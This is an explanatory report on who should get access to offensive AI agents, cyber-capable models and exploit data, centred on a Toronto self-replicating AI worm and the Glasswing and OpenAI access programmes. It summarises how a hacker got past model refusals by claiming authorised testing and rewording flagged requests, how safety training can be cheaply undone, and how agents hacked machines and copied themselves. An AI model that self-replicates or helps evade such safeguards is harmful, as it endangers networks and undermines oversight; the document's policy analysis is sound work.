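# Restricted access to offensive AI agents, tools and exploit data, and how well it has worked

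## What is being restricted, and what restricted access means

Restricted access means sharing a potentially dangerous product of research only with people its holder has checked, on terms the holder sets. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, built by a team led from the University of Toronto. The worm uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine it reaches. The team published its results but withheld the code, which it intends to share with researchers who pass a vetting process that the university is still setting up.

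The team separated its finding from its artifacts. The finding is that a program of this kind can spread through an ordinary corporate network. An artifact is a usable product of the same research, such as code, a model, a dataset or a set of prompts. Research on AI and hacking tends to produce both, because researchers usually learn whether an AI system can break into computers by building one that does.

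A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to prepare a fix, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most real attacks rely on publicly known flaws that the victim has not fixed, or on misconfiguration, as Guan and colleagues note on their project's web page. Penetration testers look for vulnerabilities and exploit them with the owner's consent, using much the same tools as criminals, which is why simply banning the tools has never been an attractive option.

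An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests. On its own, either kind only produces text. The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

### What each artifact would save an attacker

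A permissive model is a version that refuses fewer security requests than the public one. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered to selected defenders in May 2026, mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. An attacker who got hold of it would therefore save the work of getting round refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. Anyone content with an open-weight model can thus get a permissive one cheaply, so a restricted permissive model is worth stealing only if it is also more capable than the open-weight ones. A company may also restrict a model because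 of its capability alone. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, recount that Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview after reporting that the model could find thousands of zero-days, although the company had not trained it specifically for security work.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much engineering work a scaffold saves. They planted nine weaknesses in a program of their own and had a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, look for them. The model found all nine when it ran inside a full pipeline with pattern-matching, a hand-written collection of exploits and a tool that catches memory errors as the program runs. Without the hand-made parts, it found none that a crash could confirm, though it cited the right line of source code for two.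 The test used only one target, built by the same team as the pipeline, and the pattern-matching may have done much of the detection. That would still be consistent with the team's argument that the capability belonged to the whole system. They also cite work in which one fixed model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computer tasks, depending on the scaffold.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that attackers need a special scaffold. In its experiments, open-weight models broke into a machine and copied themselves onto it using general-purpose scaffolds not tuned for the task. But the experimenters supplied the target's address, and they regard the copying, not the break-in, as their main contribution, so a harder target might still require specialised engineering. Withholding a scaffold probably hinders attackers most when their model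 is weak and their target is well defended.

An exploit dataset spares its users the slow work of turning a published description of a flaw into working code. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes such datasets as scarce because each entry takes expert labour, but it also presents a system that reduces that labour. The system produced verified exploits for 428 of the 841 entries it was given from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $2.77. Whether that average is per attempt or per success, the whole run cost less than $2,400, excluding the cost of building the system. Withholding such a dataset therefore does little to hinder a competent attacker. Withholding a collection of zero-day exploits matters more, because attackers have no public description to start from and the targets have no fix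 to protect them.

Prompts and attack logs save attackers trial and error. The log of a successful attack by an agent records which steps worked, in what order and against what target. For this reason, the public release for *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) leaves out the raw logs and exploit instructions and gives anonymised outcomes instead. Not all such material is equally sensitive. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes a plan to release the text of its 1,554 prompts only to researchers who apply, but the prompts come from four earlier datasets that other groups had already released, so the restriction mostly withholds the sorting and labelling.

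A test environment, a mock network for running an agent safely, probably saves an attacker the least work. It contains no means of attack, and defenders need it to try out countermeasures. It still carries a small risk, because an attacker tuning a scaffold needs somewhere to test it. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test environment, a network of 33 machines, but withhold the worm.

### Forms of release

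The vocabulary of restricted access comes from an earlier argument about language models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible misuse. The debate that followed was largely about which information a developer should publish. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, argued that this question was too narrow. A model is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He called this arrangement structured access. It requires controls on use (who may do what with the system) and on modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain or rebuild the system can remove the controls on use.

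Shevlane objects to withholding selected pieces of information because, he argues, practical know-how does not divide neatly into good and bad uses. Recipients either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had the full chatbot, and everyone else had nothing they could use. How well withholding a component restricts access therefore depends on how hard the component is to replace.

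*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a scale of six levels, drawn from releases between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. It treats gating, which means selecting who gets access, as a separate choice, so a developer can gate a hosted system or a download. A slightly different list, ordered from most control to least, is more useful for offensive research, where much of the restricted material is code and data.

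| Form of release | What the holder can monitor | What the holder can limit | What the holder can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the holder's own facility | Nearly everything the visitor does | Tools, time, and what leaves the building | All further use, but not what the visitor remembers |
| Hosted access through an interface | Every request and answer | Users, purposes, number of requests | Access, for one user or for all, but not answers already given |
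| A copy under agreement | What the recipient reports or an audit finds | Who receives it and, by contract, what they do with it | The right to use it; deletion depends on the recipient |
| A gated download | Who applied and who downloaded | Who may download | Future downloads only |
| Full publication | Download counts, at most | Licence terms, which a criminal will ignore | Nothing, in practice |

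*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) favours tight control of offensive agents. Their holder would run them only in audited, isolated replicas of real systems, and use them there to train defence-only agents that it could release more safely.

Hosted access gives developers most of the same controls at far larger scale. Toh and Jain list monitoring, rate limits, revocation, updated safeguards, investigation of abuse and, eventually, retiring the model. The developer loses all of these with a downloaded copy. But hosting has gaps too. Solaiman points out that approved users can share a screen or a password, and Shevlane notes that someone could train a new model on the old one's answers. And once a hosted model has written a working exploit for a user, no interface lets the developer take it back, even by closing the account.

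Shevlane surveyed technical aids for restricting copies that run on the recipient's own hardware, such as expiring licence keys, encrypted parameters and compiled code that people cannot easily read, and judged such copies hard to control. Happe and colleagues note that language models can now turn compiled programs back into source code, which makes control harder still. Providers must therefore rely mostly on contracts, which work best on recipients with a reputation or a grant to lose. Gated downloads usually have no such contract. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism once people can download the system, because researchers share things within their circles, though it still creates some obstacle.

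Projects often release some components and withhold others, but they disagree about which component is dangerous. Riegler and colleagues plan to publish their attack scaffold, arguing that a reader could rebuild it from the paper anyway, but to share the harmful text their attacks drew from a commercial model only with researchers who ask for it. Guan and colleagues withhold their scaffold and omit details from the paper that would help a reader rebuild it. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which studies attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, plans to publish its testing software but restrict access to the ready-to-run prompts, the logs and the attack texts.

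### How much access an approved person gets

Whoever approves a user must still decide how much access to give them. The most detailed treatment of this question concerns outside evaluators, who test companies' models for dangerous capabilities, ideally before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into model access, model information and time.

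Model access can be black-box, where the evaluator sends requests and reads answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal workings. Model information covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal test results and its safeguards; at the fullest level of disclosure, it also includes the design of the company's scaffold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3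 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They argue for the higher levels because shallow access lets dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. Higher levels also give the evaluator more material that could leak.

These levels measure how deeply an evaluator can look into a model, not how much harm a dishonest evaluator could do. Charnock and colleagues class "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, under black-box access because using one doesn't require seeing its internals. Yet such a model may well be the most useful item in the taxonomy to someone planning a break-in. White-box access matters more to someone trying to steal the model, because it improves their chances of reconstructing the parameters.

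### How restriction fails

A holder can approve the wrong person, who then misuses what the holder meant to provide. Better vetting makes this less likely, and if the artifact is hosted, the misuse may show up in the logs.

The artifact can also leak to people nobody approved. In a leak of access, an outsider uses the artifact on the holder's machines, for instance with a borrowed password, and the holder can cut the outsider off. The holder cannot recall a leaked copy.

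Somebody else may instead obtain a substitute, another artifact good enough for the same purpose. Building one independently, without any leak, is called replication. Neither vetting nor security prevents replication, and the holder may never hear of it. Substitutes also limit how long restriction stays effective, even when everything else works. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

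An accident at Anthropic in March 2026 shows why access to a hosted model is easier to restrict than access to a downloaded scaffold. Claude Code is a programming assistant, not an attack tool, but it has the same two parts, a scaffold that runs on the user's computer and a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that a routine update mistakenly included a file pointing to the scaffold's full source code, and that developers had mirrored the code across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. By the next day Anthropic had pushed GitHub to remove more than 8,000 copies and derivatives, according to Newser's *Anthropic Accidently Leaks Code Behind Its Hit Tool* (2026), but removing code from GitHub doesn't delete copies on private disks. The model's parameters did not leak, so anyone who wanted to run the copied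 scaffold with Anthropic's model still needed an account, which Anthropic could close.

Hosting gives that protection only while the parameters stay private. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the parameters later. Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

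## Four views on who should get these artifacts

In April 2026 two American AI companies announced, a week apart, who would get access to their models that are good at breaking into software. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could show that they were defenders. Some security researchers thought both kinds of restriction were largely pointless. The announcements also raised the question of why companies should be making this choice at all.

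Most people in this debate expect similar capability to spread soon. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) called worldwide availability almost certain. People disagree about what anyone can usefully do in the meantime. The debate is mostly about hosted models, so the reasoning applies imperfectly to research code such as the Toronto worm, which a holder usually shares by handing over a copy.

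### Approved partners first

Anthropic's programme for Claude Mythos Preview is called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

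The argument for giving software makers access first is that an attacker can exploit a flaw until somebody fixes it, but a maker who finds it first can remove it for everyone who installs the update. If makers get a head start, attackers who later obtain a similar model should find fewer flaws to exploit. Anthropic hopes this will give defenders a durable advantage.

A small group can protect the public only if many people depend on its software. Anthropic therefore chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

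The argument also assumes that the developer cannot yet make the model safe for everyone. Anthropic wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model of this class generally. Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn them into exploits and join those into a complete attack.

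Willison (2026), who was neither at the company nor among its approved partners, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create publicity, but he believed the warning, partly because open-source maintainers had begun to say that AI-generated bug reports, which used to be mostly worthless, were now often good. He thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

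Anthropic presents the small group as a first stage, and expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. By October 2026 it was taking applications for three tiers of access, aiming to reach defenders as widely as it responsibly could, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. This view is about who should get access first, and it fails if the first recipients cannot use the extra time. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and fixing them, so a partner that finds flaws faster than it can fix them benefits less from a head start.

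### Broad access after identity checks

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find the vulnerabilities in "my code" might come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it. A safeguard based only on the request must allow both or block both, and OpenAI thinks past restrictions have obstructed a good deal of honest work this way. In April, OpenAI concluded that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, so developers should put more of their effort into checking users and less into limiting what the model will do.

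OpenAI wants to check applicants against clear criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate as much of this as it can. It favors this approach because no staff could judge so many applicants one by one, and because it considers it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, one of its cybersecurity researchers, told reporters that nobody should be picking winners and losers in this field, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

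*Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published in the same month as Glasswing, argues against limiting access to a very small number of approved partners. OpenAI reasons that criminals can already do real harm with mid-range models, so they gain from any delay in equipping defenders, and that the defenders who need help include hospitals, school districts and water utilities as well as large software companies. OpenAI admits that many of these smaller organizations could not operate such a model themselves and plans to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. This narrows the difference between the two companies' positions, since a water utility that depends on its vendor would be in much the same position under Glasswing.

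OpenAI rejects unrestricted release too. Under its approach, which it calls "controlled acceleration", more powerful or permissive models come with stricter vetting, monitoring and conditions of use. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, which is similar to what Anthropic did.

The two companies differed more over which models to give everyone else. OpenAI judged in April that its existing safeguards reduced cyber risk enough to release its current models broadly, and it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for stronger future models. Anthropic said two months later that adequate safeguards for Mythos-class models did not exist. Both judgments could have been right, because they concerned different models. But a developer as confident as OpenAI needs an approved list only for its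 most permissive versions, whereas Anthropic thought it needed one for the whole model.

This view relies heavily on the checks. Proof of identity shows who an applicant is and makes them easier to hold to account, but it is weaker evidence of what they intend. OpenAI therefore also monitors use, and warns that customers whose use it cannot see may get less access to the permissive models.

### Open release

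Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models he was doing authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. OpenAI could cite this case as a reason to check users, because the requests revealed so little about his intentions. But Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well with an open-weight model on his own computer, where nobody would check him or his requests. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk, mainly by tightening the security of public and private systems.

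Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, goes further and doubts that the restricted model was so special. He founded AISLE, whose AI system finds and fixes software flaws, and he divides that work into scanning a large body of code, spotting the flaw, discarding false alarms, writing the fix and, sometimes, building an exploit. He found that small open-weight models could do much of the spotting once someone had shown them the right piece of code. A defender can therefore run cheap models over all of its code, and the wider coverage makes up for their lower intelligence. Fort worries that presenting one restricted model as indispensable will discourage organisations from using the tools they already have and concentrate an important means of defence in one company's hands.

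Fort has a commercial interest in the claim that the system around the model matters more than the model itself, though he is candid about the limits of his tests. He accepts that Mythos Preview was distinctly better than other models at building exploits, and expects that gap to narrow when open models get proper tools. He replies that defenders need full exploits much less often than they need reliable discovery and repair. This is a good answer to defenders who feel left out, but it seems to me a poor argument against Anthropic, whose main worry was exploit building.

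 If he is right, restriction costs outside defenders fairly little and denies attackers the one ability they could not easily get elsewhere.

Other advocates base their case on the number and variety of defenders. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe, a long-time security practitioner, opposes a US ban on Mythos. In his experience, attackers could already get into most networks when they chose, so he argues that more zero-days help them little. Defenders are short of labour, which he thinks AI agents could supply. He expects that making a model dependable for defensive work will take a lot of experimentation, and he wants everyone from junior engineers to graduate students to be able to take part.

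Saxe also appeals to precedent. People raised the same fears about strong encryption in the 1990s, and later about Metasploit (a public toolkit of exploits), fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until it crashes) and Kali Linux (an operating system that comes with hacking tools installed). Each time, he argues, defenders gained more than attackers. He would accept restrictions on a model if the evidence changed. Part of his evidence is that successful attacks have not visibly surged since AI tools arrived. But developers were restricting some of their strongest models during part of that time, so this is weak evidence about what unrestricted release would do.

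*AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that open projects let a community share the work of detecting flaws, verifying them, coordinating the response and distributing fixes, while closed projects leave all of it to a single vendor. Open models also let a hospital or a bank analyse sensitive data on its own machines and inspect the tool it relies on. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, adds that broad scientific scrutiny reveals weaknesses that would stay hidden in a closed model. This also applies to attack research, because other scientists can repeat an experiment with an AI worm only if they have the worm or can build one.

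This side can cite an intrusion at Hugging Face. According to ABI Research, closed models refused to reverse-engineer the exploit, so the company's team used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* concludes that defenders should treat open models as their foundation, not as a fallback. A supporter of identity checks could answer that a defender with prior approval might not have been refused. But defenders would have to apply in advance. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is a long wait during an intrusion.

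Some organisations support open models while using restricted ones. In July, CrowdStrike (2026), a security company and Glasswing partner, joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that calls for open models, shared tools and a widely distributed community of defenders. The membership list in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* includes six of Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners. A company can consistently want early use of the strongest model for itself and good open models for everybody.

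These writers defend open models and open security tools, but releasing a collection of zero-day exploits would be harder for them to defend. Fort's company measures its success by whether maintainers accept its reports and patches, which is very different from publishing exploits for unfixed flaws.

### State control, or not building the artifact

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By early June, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. The case for public control starts from the fact that whoever picks the first recipients also decides whose customers and patients get protection first, and those people have no say. The company may also be selling to the recipients it picks. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants once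 the free credits ran out. OpenAI objects to deciding centrally who may defend themselves, but that objection also applies to OpenAI, since it writes the criteria and runs the checks.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that private choice is also inconsistent, since one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. They want developers to release a model's parameters only where there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. AI safety institutes and other experts would set the thresholds and governments would enforce them, so the rules would be public but companies would still hold the models. Open-release advocates find the record so far reassuring, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel do not, because nobody can recall a published model once it proves harmful.

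Anthropic partly agrees. It has suggested that an independent body bringing together public and private organisations might be best placed to do such work in the medium term. Anthropic already works with the US government to review applicants for its highest tier.

Under a more thorough form of state control, a government would hold the artifact and decide every use of it. The government would at least be answerable to voters, and it has experience of clearing people for secret work. But governments also attack computers, and an agency that spies as well as defends has a reason to leave some flaws unfixed. Companies might hesitate to let such an agency search their systems. Defenders in other countries would depend on the goodwill of a government that has no obligation to help them.

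The remaining option is not to build the artifact, which removes the risk that someone will steal it or that its makers will approve the wrong recipient. Hugging Face holds a limited version of this position. It advises against agents with nearly full autonomy, because people might lose control of them, and prefers agents that are limited to actions people have set in advance and need human approval for certain steps. This preference is slightly at odds with its support for open code, since anyone who can edit such an agent can remove the approval step.

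Refusing to build offensive agents makes most sense if others will not build them soon, or if researchers can learn what they need some other way. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that neither condition holds. An attacker who wants profit and does not care who the victim is can run an agent against thousands of targets at little extra cost, and can make money even if most attempts fail. Safety training and output filters will not stop someone who controls an open-weight model. Defenders who decline to build offensive agents would therefore have to learn how such agents work from successful attacks.

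The paper proposes building the agents and staging their release by capability. Developers would save successive versions of an agent, test each on a standard set of offensive tasks and assign it to a tier that determines where and how it may run. The most capable versions would stay in the isolated networks described earlier, separate from the defence-only agents they help to train. This proposal combines parts of several views, since developers would build the artifact, restrict it closely and publish what they learn from it.

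The same paper argues that access controls fail because restricted models leak or other people rebuild them, yet its proposal depends on access controls. A few copies in isolated networks may, however, be easier to guard than a service with thousands of users. The line between offensive and defensive agents is also blurred, because the paper proposes turning the offensive agent's discoveries into regression tests. These tests check that an old flaw has not come back, often by trying to trigger it.

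### Differential access: fitting the rules to the risk

AI developers who follow a 2025 framework called differential access don't have to choose one view for everything. They shape access to give defenders an advantage over attackers, and restrict it more as capability rises. Under "promote access", they spread low-risk tools as widely as they can, including by open release. Under "manage access", they check users and give more to those they trust more. Under "deny by default", they limit the most dangerous capabilities to a select few.

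To choose among these, a developer first rates its model on a scale like that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (a practitioner) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The model's highest score on any kind of task is the one that counts. The developer then assesses how well each possible recipient can use and protect the tool, which is called its maturity, and how much depends on that recipient. Four example schemes built this way resemble the views that companies defended a year later.

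| Example scheme | Approach | Who gets what | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for critical infrastructure | Promote | Many startups and security vendors get early access, with few checks | Broad access |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Manage | Many ethical hackers and academics can request exploits after identity checks, with extra logging | Broad access after identity checks |
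| Rapid response force | Manage | A small coalition of companies with very widely used products gets advanced models | Approved partners first |
| Attack testing as a service | Deny by default | The owner, possibly a government, runs the system and gives defenders the results | State control |

The framework does not include the option of refusing to build. Even at the highest level of risk, it calls for some defenders to benefit, because otherwise they would be unprepared when an enemy obtained the same capability, a danger it calls an "offensive overhang". Its examples for "deny by default" include AI worms that are much better than existing malware at evading detection and network defences. The Toronto worm is this sort of program, though it is unclear whether it is good enough at evasion to qualify.

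Matching access to risk settles the dispute only among people who agree about the risk. The scale measures what a model can do, whereas Uren cares about what it adds to the tools attackers already have. The framework partly allows for this, because under it a developer may do better to promote access when open models already match a restricted one. The right level of restriction for a model can therefore fall even if the model doesn't change. By the framework's own account, threat modelling, the work of setting out who might attack whom and how, is not yet good enough to calibrate the levels. The framework also leaves the rating largely to developers, which is what supporters of public control object to.

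### Where the views part

The four views differ in how they answer six questions. The answers may depend on the artifact, so someone could consistently favour releasing a set of prompts openly and tightly restricting a set of zero-day exploits.

- Can researchers publish a finding and keep the artifact back without spoiling the science? If other people can check the finding anyway, the scientific case for open release loses much of its force.
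- Does vetting work? OpenAI's approach needs it most, because nobody can know thousands of applicants personally. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large and familiar organisations, but that method cannot serve the hundreds of thousands it eventually wants to reach.
- Will the artifact stay with the people approved to have it? Each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. A government store has fewer recipients and may be a more tempting target.
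- How soon will attackers have a substitute? Anthropic's plan assumes a useful interval of perhaps 6 to 12 months. If the real interval is a few weeks, restriction mostly inconveniences defenders.
- Who gains while it lasts? Time helps defenders only if they fix things, and the large companies that get access first may not be the ones in most need of help.
- Who should decide? Evidence can show whether companies choose recipients well. It cannot settle whether the choice should be theirs, and someone could approve of every name on Anthropic's list and still object to Anthropic's having drawn it up.

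## Publishing a finding while withholding the dangerous part

People trust a scientific claim partly because others can repeat the work. Repeating an experiment with an AI agent that breaks into computers requires that agent or one like it. Researchers who withhold theirs leave readers to take some of the result on trust, and how much depends on which parts they withhold.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues built a mock company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices, each with at least one known flaw or misconfiguration. In each of 15 trials, they released a single copy of their worm into the network and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm took administrator control of 23.1 machines (70%) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (62%).

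The worm succeeded largely by making many attempts. Over the 15 runs, it tried 954 times to take over a machine, identified the planted flaw in 785 attempts, gained control in 346 and copied itself in 306. Guan and colleagues describe their 44% exploitation success rate as a share of all attempts, but by their own counts it is the share of attempts in which the worm had already identified the flaw. The rate for all attempts is 36%. Anyone can make this correction from the published figures without seeing the code.

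The paper also discloses that the network was easy to attack, since every machine was vulnerable, none ran defensive software, and each could reach all the others. In the main runs, the worm's copies sent their requests to processors that the team supplied, so these runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own language model on a captured machine. The team tested that separately, and it worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The claim that the worm can run on stolen computing power depends heavily on this much smaller test.

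Guan and colleagues don't name the model, but they say it is an unmodified open-weight one, published in 2025, that runs on a single high-end graphics processor. They outline the scaffold, which divides an attack into phases and assigns jobs such as planning or checking the plan to separate model calls. They leave out some of those jobs, most of the tools, their solutions to a list of engineering problems, and all the code. Before publishing, they took advice from Canadian security and defence bodies and altered the paper significantly.

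They also left out one dangerous feature, concealment, so anyone who stole the worm would get a rather conspicuous program. The omission takes little away from the science, because the experiment tested whether the worm could spread, not whether it could evade detection. The protection is only partial, though, because Guan and colleagues expect that an attacker could direct the same reasoning towards hiding the worm.

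Withholding the model's name seems harder to justify. Only a limited number of open-weight models from 2025 fit on one such processor, so a capable attacker could try the best of them. Without the name, other scientists cannot find out whether the result depends on one unusual model or would hold for most models of that size, which defenders would very much want to know.

### What critics could and could not examine

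Outside experts mostly argued about what the result meant for real companies. In *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said he did not doubt that AI-driven spread was a real and growing capability, but objected that the targets were deliberately vulnerable. Companies have monitoring, login barriers and other defences that could change the outcome a great deal. He added that a worm carrying its own model has to move very large files around a network, which defenders could notice. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit institute for AI security, accepted the finding and thought it was "bigger than Mythos". *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) reported that some experts saw no cause for panic.

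None of the experts Goldman quoted complained about the missing code. O'Reilly could criticise the weaknesses of the test network without it because the paper describes them in enough detail. But press comment is a weak substitute for checking the work. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* noted that the model was undisclosed. Its one outside expert, David Lie, works at the same university as the researchers and is thanked in the paper for feedback on the manuscript.

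A more serious doubt concerns why the worm worked. Its scaffold includes a library of attack guidance, from which it selects advice to suit the situation, and a searchable collection of known flaws and ways to exploit them. The experiment supports the claim that a small model can reason its way into unfamiliar machines if the attack guidance is general. But if the guidance happens to fit the flaws that the same team planted, the worm was partly following instructions. This matters for policy because an attacker who had only the model would then be much further from a working worm.

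Guan and colleagues offer some evidence for the first reading. The worm did about equally well on catalogued flaws (52%) and on general weaknesses for which no ready-made exploit existed (55%), and about as well without standard hacking toolkits as with them. It also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended. For two of those machines, however, the worm had a document containing public exploit instructions. Those results show that it can quickly use new advice, which is worrying, but they are little evidence of whether it can devise an attack without advice. Outsiders would have to read the worm's guidance library to judge that, and the team withheld it.

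The team plans to publish its test network, which would let other researchers partly check the claim by running their own agents on the same 33 machines. Similar results would show that worms of this kind are possible, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the fault might lie in the new team's scaffold. Checking the claim this way also requires building a second worm, so withholding the first may encourage people to build more.

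*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also reports open-weight models breaking into machines and copying themselves, and iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* noted that the Toronto program was not the only AI worm. These reports make the general finding easier to believe, but they do not confirm the success rates or the explanation for them.

### Whether anyone can get the code

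iTnews reported in its account of the paper that the University of Toronto had established a vetting process. The team's own web page is less definite: the researchers are working with the university to establish one, through which "qualified researchers" may request the code for defensive research. There is no public sign that the process has opened or that anyone has been admitted.

The wording may also exclude people who suspect that the result is overstated and want the code to test it, since that is not obviously defensive research. A scheme that admits only people building countermeasures would help security but do little for the science.

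Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, has since made a similar argument about companies' AI models. He wants universities to examine new models for cybersecurity threats before companies release them, and so act as a "transparency bridge" to the public (Pinto, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*). His reasoning would also apply to a worm held by a university.

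Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they had to improvise new institutional processes for the work. They call for shared standards on what to redact and how to give vetted researchers access, drawing partly on biosecurity, where this has been tried at least twice with very different results.

### Why redaction failed for bird flu

In 2011, two teams made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

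That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would find a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need. The board could not order this. The editors of *Science* said their response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for supplying the missing information to responsible scientists who asked for it.

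The government never produced a workable plan, partly because of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The papers were not classified, so an agency that held the full versions for distribution might have had to release them to anyone who asked.

Export controls created a second difficulty for the scheme, because many of the people who needed the withheld details worked outside the United States. US rules exempt basic research that scientists publish openly, but details held back from publication could lose the exemption, and sending them to an approved researcher abroad might then require a licence. The Dutch government considered that Fouchier needed an export licence even to send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012.

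Classifying the work would have solved the records problem but created a worse one, because most flu scientists have no security clearance and could not have read it. The US government would also have had difficulty classifying results already held by a laboratory in Rotterdam. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board made its recommendation.

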